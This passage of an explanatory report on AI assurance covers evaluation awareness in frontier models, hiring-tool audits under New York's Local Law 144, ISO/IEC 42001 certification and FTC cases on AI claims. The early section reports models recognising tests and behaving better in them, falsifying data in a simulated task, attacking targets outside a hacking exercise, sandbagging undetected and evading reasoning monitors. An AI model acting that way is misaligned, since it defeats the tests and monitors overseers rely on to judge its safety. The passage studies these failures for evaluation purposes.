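It is much weaker evidence about the requirement itself. "Didn't quite meet the bar" includes no score or threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether the model missed by a little or a lot. The Preparedness Framework doesn't give a threshold either. The closest it comes is an example of a safety argument, that a model shows "sufficiently minimal indications of misaligned behaviors". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later. That model may have easily met the same requirement, or the requirement may have changed.

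### When a model recognises a test

All these frameworks, and the laws that refer to them, rely on tests to predict how a model will behave in use. A model that can distinguish tests from real use may behave well only in the tests.

OpenAI found signs of this in GPT-6 Astra. It re-ran 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and used a monitoring program to look for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission. The program flagged 34 cases for Astra, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks, up from 2.8% for Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original, real conversations, which came from several models.

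OpenAI then left out every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. So the awareness of testing that Astra expressed doesn't explain the improvement. This check can't detect when a model recognises a test without saying so in its written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over that reasoning than Sol.

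The outside evaluator Apollo Research found signs of awareness more often in its own tests for deception and sabotage, in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo concluded that, given the signs of awareness and its three days of testing, low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment (whether it acts as its developer and users intend).

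Apollo was right to be careful, because a model's ability to recognise tests can make its measured rate of misbehaviour slightly too low or far too low. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 tests, and behaves perfectly in the 400 that it recognises as tests. The measured rate is 1%, and the rate in the other 600 is about 1.7%. Now suppose that only 100 of the 1,000 tests include an incentive to misbehave, and that the model recognises 95 of these because they look like traps. If it misbehaves in the other five, the measured rate is 0.5%, even though it misbehaved every time there was an incentive and it didn't recognise the test. If the same share of customers' tasks include an incentive, and the model never mistakes them for tests, it will misbehave in 10% of them.

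More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the 0.5% would still be the rate for a model that detects it is being observed. This is an unusual failure of construct validity because the model helps cause it. OpenAI writes in the card that such tests can be "treated similarly to contaminated evals", meaning tests that appeared in the model's training data.

The problem affects tests of capability too. A model that deliberately does badly could stay below a threshold and avoid the safeguards required above it. Under the Preparedness Framework, the developer either finds a test method that overcomes this or assumes a conservative upper bound on the model's capability. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model could do so undetected by its monitors.

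OpenAI's marketing was less cautious than its system card. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, called Astra "our most aligned model", citing a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often suspected that these environments, too, were fake, so the 12% might overstate how often it would attack a real target. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caveat to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

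Results for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, were harder to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarises OpenAI's findings that it showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra but scored about the same on most alignment tests. He takes the similar scores to mean that OpenAI is losing ground, since he expects tests to become more misleading over time. The scores alone can neither confirm this nor rule it out.

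Evidence from real use would avoid part of the problem, because a model is less likely to treat a customer's request for help with a spreadsheet as a test. OpenAI now monitors GPT-6.2 Astra's tool use for this kind of misbehaviour when the model works for customers. But the monitors depend partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of that reasoning in some tests.

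## What a developer can claim after an assessment

Frontier developers set out their claims in long system cards, but most AI vendors put a single line on a sales page. Even if the CV-ranking tool misses 40% of qualified applicants, its vendor could truthfully write, "Aligned with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, tested with AI Verify, audited under Local Law 144, conforms to AISVS, certified to ISO/IEC 42001."

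### Five claims in order of strength

| Claim | What must be true | Who checked | What a reader may not infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Aligned with" | Someone used the document when designing or running the system | Usually nobody outside the company | That the system met any requirement |
| "Tested with" | Someone ran the named tests on some version of the system | Often the developer | That the results were good |
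| "Audited" | An auditor examined the system or the company and reported the findings | The auditor, whose independence depends on the scheme | That there was a pass mark |
| "Conforms to" | The system or company meets every applicable requirement, at the stated level | Anyone, including the developer | That an outsider agrees |
| "Certified to" | A certification body found that the requirements were met and issued a certificate | A third party | That the certificate covers the behaviour of the product on sale |

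The order reflects how much the developer commits itself to and whether anyone else confirms it, but it is a poor guide to how much a buyer learns about the system. A buyer can learn more about how the tool treats applicants from a "tested with" claim accompanied by the results than from a certificate for the vendor's management procedures.

The order of "audited" and "conforms to" is also debatable. An outside auditor may support the claim that a system was audited, while a developer can claim conformance on its own. But a system conforms only if it meets every applicable requirement. A developer that met all but one of the applicable requirements at AISVS Level 2 can report that result, but it can't say that its system conforms at Level 2.

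"Aligned with" is the weakest of the five claims because it is hard to disprove. The NIST framework doesn't define conformity, so a vendor that read two pages of it and one that worked through all 72 outcomes can both use the phrase. A vendor can make the claim more informative by publishing which outcomes it worked on, what it did for each, and which ones it left out.

Some labels look like certificates without being any. For a CV-ranking tool, the CE marking rests on the vendor's own assessment.

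### What an exact claim names

A reader needs six details to know what a claim covers:

- The document and its version. AISVS identifiers include the version because a requirement's number can change between editions.
- The requirements or level covered. A vendor that checked only access control hasn't checked the tool for bias.
- The version of the system, including its filters and settings if these affect the result.
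- The assessor, and whether the assessor works for the vendor.
- The date of the assessment.
- The exclusions, such as languages, features or groups of users that nobody tested.

An exact claim for the CV-ranking tool could read: "From 2 to 13 November 2026, Marlow Labs, an outside laboratory that we hired, checked version 4.1 of our tool against Level 1 of AISVS 1.0. The tool met every requirement that applied. Marlow did not test the mobile app, and it treated the requirements on agents as not applicable because the tool has none." (The laboratory is invented.)

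The full claim won't fit on a badge, but the vendor can print a short version with a link to it. The details in the full claim also show when it is out of date, for example because the vendor has replaced version 4.1 with version 4.2.

### "Tested with" AI Verify

AI Verify is a testing framework with a software toolkit. Singapore's IMDA launched it in 2022 and made the toolkit open source in 2023. A developer can run the toolkit on its own computers, without showing the model to anyone else, and share the resulting report with customers.

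The framework combines process checks with technical tests. For the process checks, the company answers questions about how it governs the system and cites documents as evidence. The original toolkit's technical tests cover fairness, robustness and explainability for models that classify or predict from tables and images.

IMDA's disclaimers limit what a company can claim. AI Verify does not set ethical standards, and IMDA does not guarantee that a tested system is safe or free of risks and biases. A vendor can therefore say which tests it ran and what results it got, but it cannot accurately say that it "passed AI Verify", because no such verdict exists.

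The choice of measure can matter as much as the result. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs, and 30 of the men and 20 of the women are qualified. The tool shortlists 33 men, 20 of them qualified, and 27 women, 10 of them qualified. The selection rate is 5.4% for women and 6.6% for men, a ratio of 0.82. But it shortlists only 50% of the qualified women, compared with 67% of the qualified men, a ratio of 0.75.

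AI Verify offers several measures of fairness, and the developer selects the one it considers relevant. A vendor that reports only the 0.82 is giving an accurate result for one measure. A vendor that says only "Tested for fairness with AI Verify" doesn't identify the measure, so a buyer should ask for the whole report.

### "Audited" under Local Law 144

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes New York's law on hiring tools, which prescribes a calculation, as the most developed audit mandate for AI. But it notes that what it means to "audit" an AI is often still vague.

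Suppose an employer's tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women for interview. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or 0.67. Under Local Law 144, the employer can publish this ratio and keep using the tool, because the law sets no minimum ratio. According to DCWP, the employer must also publish the audit date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, the number whose category is unknown, and the date it started using the tool. It can then truthfully write that an independent auditor has audited the tool for bias.

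Many readers would compare the 0.67 with the 0.8 threshold in US federal guidance on employee selection, which treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a general sign of adverse impact. *Null Compliance* describes this "four-fifths rule" as a rule of thumb that can prompt further investigation. Whether a ratio is above or below 0.8 doesn't determine whether there was unlawful discrimination. New York City didn't include the rule in Local Law 144, but the employer with the 0.67 ratio may still have to defend the tool under anti-discrimination law.

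A ratio is weaker evidence of a real difference when there are few applicants. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the difference between selection rates of 30% and 20% is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the tool had selected three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio would also be 0.67, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 1.00. DCWP has not set a specific requirement for statistical significance.

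An employer can also rely on an audit of data pooled from several employers, provided that employer contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. The employers can be hiring for different kinds of jobs. Suppose a law firm's tool selects 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.67. The firm pools its data with that of other employers, which selected 600 of 2,000 men and 600 of 2,000 women. The pooled rates are 30.0% and 29.5%, and the published ratio is 0.98. The firm has followed the pooling rule, but applicants can't use the published ratio to tell how the tool works at the firm.

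*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law also doesn't specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone, the whole hiring decision, or part of it. An audit of the tool alone would miss recruiters who routinely ignore its recommendations of women. The law leaves the auditor to decide much about access, evidence and interpretation.

### What the study of 391 employers found

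*Null Compliance* examined what a job seeker could find out under the law. For the study, 155 Cornell University students looked for audit reports and for the notices that tell applicants about a tool. They searched for 391 employers, drawn at random from a list of 511 that consisted mainly of large internship providers and companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

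| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both a report and a notice that met the researchers' understanding of the law.

The other 380 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use hiring tools at all, and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. The law applies if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives equal weight to the tool's score and an interview could argue that the law doesn't cover its use, while an employer that gives the same tool's score the most weight needs an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

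Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but when they find no audit for an employer, they can't tell whether it needed one. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but this is weak evidence that New York's hiring tools are fair, because employers could choose what to publish. In a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several audit providers had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. An employer might withhold an audit on legal advice, because the penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio of 0.67 could help applicants win a much more expensive lawsuit.

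The reports also left out about 20% of the ratios under the rule for groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Most of the missing ratios were for Indigenous groups.

The study's results may not apply to warehouses or restaurants, because companies that hire Cornell graduates mostly offer professional jobs. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants. The search took place within months of the start of enforcement, and publication may have changed since.

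### The Comptroller's review

The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit examined how the city enforced Local Law 144 against employers. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* gives the audit period as July 2023 to June 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the city's department had found one.

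Both teams applied the same law, so the difference suggests that the department's reviews were poor. However, the 17 instances are only potential violations, and the sample of companies is too small to give a reliable rate for the whole city.

The Comptroller ran into the same obstacle as the students. In an audit summary reposted by 100percentbronx (2025), the Comptroller says the department had trouble identifying non-compliance when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post an audit. That makes it hard to catch the employers with the most to hide. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city has promised improvements. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) separately orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

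A central register of hiring tools would help more than stricter reviews of the audits that employers already publish. If employers had to register each tool or state why the law didn't apply to it, an inspector could check the stated reason. The city currently has no public repository even for the audits.

### "Conforms to" and "certified to" ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines that control how an organisation develops or uses AI. An organisation can assess itself and declare that it conforms, but to get a certificate it has to pay an outside certification body to audit it.

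The requirements are in the main clauses, which cover the organisation and its context, leadership, planning, resources and competence, operation, performance evaluation, and improvement, according to the Estonian standards body EVS. For example, the CV-ranking vendor's managers must set an AI policy, and the company must assess the risks, audit its own procedures and correct the faults it finds. Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* adds that the organisation must then apply appropriate controls from Annex A.

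| Annex | Contents | Status | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Control objectives and controls | Normative | Check whether the company considered each control and uses those it selected |
| B | Guidance on implementing the controls | Normative, but advisory | Ask about the company's method, but not fail it for choosing another |
| C | Possible objectives and sources of risk | Informative | Look for risks the company overlooked |
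| D | Use in different sectors and with other management standards | Informative | Use it as background |

Although Annex B is normative, a company doesn't have to justify each piece of advice that it leaves out.

The statement of applicability links the requirements to the controls. SureCloud's *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls*, a guide from a compliance software company, counts 38 controls in nine areas. The company being assessed must list each control, state whether it applies, and give a reason. A control that is critical for a lender's credit decisions could be irrelevant to a team that uses AI only to search internal documents. An auditor who finds an exclusion without a credible reason can report it as a fault.

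A buyer who can get the statement of applicability will learn more from it than from the certificate. Two vendors can hold the same certificate even if one applied all 38 controls and the other justified leaving out ten. A buyer who cares about training data quality can check whether the vendor applied the data controls and what reasons it gave for excluding any.

### Why the certificate doesn't cover the model's behaviour

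One of the controls in Annex A requires the organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems, and to specify criteria for using those tests. The standard can't supply the criteria, because it applies to everything from medical software to film recommendations.

As with EN 18286, an auditor can find that the CV-ranking vendor followed its test procedure even though the tool missed 40% of qualified applicants. If the procedure requires an investigation only when the tool misses more than 50%, the vendor can keep its certificate without investigating the result.

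A good auditor may ask why the vendor chose 50%. If the vendor has assessed that missing qualified people does serious harm, a limit of 50% is hard to reconcile with that assessment, and the auditor could report that the vendor isn't treating its own risks. But that finding would still concern how the vendor manages the risk, and the auditor can do the whole audit without submitting any CVs to the tool.

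The certificate also covers only the parts of the company within its scope. A large company could certify the department that builds its document search, while a different department outside that scope builds a CV-ranking tool. "We are ISO/IEC 42001 certified" would then be true of part of the company, but it would mislead readers on the CV tool's sales page.

The "EN" in *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026*, the Slovenian edition listed by iTeh Standards (2026), may also confuse the vendor's European customers. It shows that ISO/IEC 42001 is now a European Standard too, but unlike EN 18286, the standard still gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

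For a buyer choosing a long-term supplier, sound procedures may still matter more than one good test result for a version the vendor will soon replace.

### Accreditation and ISO/IEC 42006

ISO and IEC publish standards, but separate certification bodies issue the certificates. The companies being audited pay these bodies, which gives certifiers a reason to be lenient. As a check, a national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the UK or COFRAC in France, assesses whether a certifier is competent and impartial enough to certify against a particular standard.

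ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets general rules for bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for AI (ISO, 2025). IEC (2025) says these additional requirements are meant to support the competence, consistency and reliability of bodies that audit and certify under ISO/IEC 42001, and it classes this certification as a third-party activity. BSI, the UK's national standards body, explains in *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) that because this certification market is new, the people who work in it need specific competence criteria. For example, an auditor experienced in factory quality systems may not know what to ask about training data.

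Accreditation bodies can use *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (iTeh Standards, 2025) as criteria when they assess certifiers. It covers the selection of audit teams, later surveillance audits, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. It also has annexes on how to calculate the length of an audit and what a certificate should contain. Without a standard way to set audit length, a certifier could win customers by offering to finish in a day.

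ISO/IEC 42006 appeared 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001, so the certifiers that issued certificates in 2024 had not been assessed against the later standard. Certifiers can also operate without accreditation, and their certificates may look much the same to a buyer as accredited ones. Buyers should therefore check the certificate's accreditation mark, its scope, and whether it is still valid.

Accreditation doesn't change what a certificate covers. The accreditation body checks the certifier, and the certifier checks the vendor's management system, so someone still has to test the tool itself.

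### Workado's 98.3%

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices to act against companies that make false or unsupported claims, so it doesn't need a special law on AI. A company needs evidence for a claim when it makes the claim, so a good test result a year later doesn't meet this requirement.

Workado sold a tool meant to detect AI-generated text. On its website, the company claimed 98.3% accuracy for text from ChatGPT, Claude, Bard and other models, and said the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. But according to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway built the model for an undergraduate thesis and named it "RoBERTa-academic-detector". They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and tested it on academic and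 other texts.

Workado ran no tests of its own on the marketing copy that its customers typically submitted. It took its 98.3% figure from the students' results on academic text. On non-academic text, some written by humans and some by AI, the best accuracy the students obtained was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-generated texts.

The last two figures are compatible. If they came from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI-generated texts, the model must have correctly classified about 96% of the human texts. The FTC's comparison with a coin toss is fair for AI-generated text but probably too harsh for the detector as a whole, since a coin toss would also mislabel about half of the human texts. The 98.3% claim still applied to a kind of text that most customers didn't submit.

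This was a failure of external validity, one of the forms of validity in NIST's Playbook. Workado gave an accuracy figure without describing the sample behind it. "98.3% accurate on research abstracts, half of them written by ChatGPT" would have been much closer to the evidence.

The FTC approved the final order in August 2025 by three votes to none. Workado may make claims about how well its detectors work only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send the FTC compliance reports. FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes a further requirement in the proposed order that Workado post a description of the supporting evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. Other AI vendors would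 do well to post such descriptions too.

### IntelliVision's "zero bias"

IntelliVision sold face recognition software for products such as home security systems. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, compares the company's claims with the evidence.

| What IntelliVision claimed | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|
| One of the highest accuracy rates on the market | On one measure of error, its algorithms were outside NIST's top 100 in December 2023 |
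| Training on millions of faces | Images of about 100,000 people, plus altered copies of those images |
| "Zero gender or racial bias" | NIST's results showed different error rates by sex and region of birth |
| Nobody could fool the system with a photo or video | The company's tests were not sufficient to support such an absolute claim |

IntelliVision submitted its algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023, so it could truthfully have advertised them as "tested by NIST". But the test results undermined its claims about accuracy and bias, and a buyer who saw only that phrase would probably have assumed that the results supported them.

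The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the final order followed in January 2025. The order prohibits IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy or lack of bias without "competent and reliable testing". FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) says that qualified people must do this testing objectively, using methods that experts generally accept. The company must record the dates, methods and results, how many images it used, how many different people they show, and any changes it made to the images. Counting people as well as images prevents a repeat of the claim about "millions of faces".

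The order also requires IntelliVision to record any information that "calls into question or contradicts the results". A buyer can ask for the same kind of record, because none of the six details in an exact claim would show that a company ran five tests and reported only the best one.

When the FTC announced the case, a violation of a final order could cost a company up to $51,744. The order lasts 20 years.

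### Who has to resolve an ambiguous word

The FTC didn't define "bias" in the IntelliVision case. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the agency's chair, wrote separately that equal error rates aren't necessarily the only or best definition. But because IntelliVision had used the word without explaining it, he thought the company needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates for men and women.

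The same reasoning could apply to "audited for bias". A reasonable employer might take the phrase to mean that the auditor found little or no bias. If the audit produced an impact ratio of 0.67, the vendor would have evidence that an audit took place, but no evidence that it found little or no bias. No court or agency has settled this question for Local Law 144 audits, and Ferguson was writing only for himself. A cautious vendor would still include the impact ratio of 0.67 next to the claim.

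Putting the figure in a footnote may not be enough. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) discusses a policy statement that the FTC proposed in July 2026. Under the proposal, inaccurate output wouldn't by itself break the law, but a company could deceive customers by misrepresenting how likely such output is. A disclosure meant to change what customers expect of a system would have to be clear and conspicuous, not buried in the terms of service. Vendors should state the exclusions in their claims just as clearly and prominently.

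### What the FTC pursues and what it leaves alone

The FTC has narrowed its approach to AI since 2025. In December 2025, it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews, because the complaint hadn't established a violation and the order burdened innovation. DiResta explains that the agency no longer treats a tool as unlawful merely because customers might misuse it, but still pursues false statements about what a product can do.

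Cox Media Group and two other firms, for example, marketed an AI service that supposedly chose advertisements based on conversations near people's smart devices. The FTC alleged that the service didn't use voice data at all and that the firms were reselling email lists from data brokers. In August 2026, the FTC finalised orders requiring the firms to pay a total of $930,000 (FTC, 2026).

These cases took a long time. IntelliVision made some of its claims from late 2018 until early 2024, and the final order came a year later. Workado advertised its accuracy figure until June 2024, 14 months before its order. Customers who bought either product before the orders had to rely on the advertising or test it themselves.

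The claims in these cases were also specific or absolute enough to check, such as 98.3%, "millions of faces" and "zero bias". A company that had written "aligned with leading practices on fairness" would have given the FTC much less to disprove. Enforcement against false claims may therefore push cautious vendors towards vaguer claims, much as California's SB 53 may discourage precise safety commitments.

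The employer could counter a vague claim by putting the exact one into its contract with the CV-ranking vendor, together with the test report and a duty to repeat the test after each major update. If the claim turns out to be false, the employer can then sue for breach of contract without waiting for the FTC.
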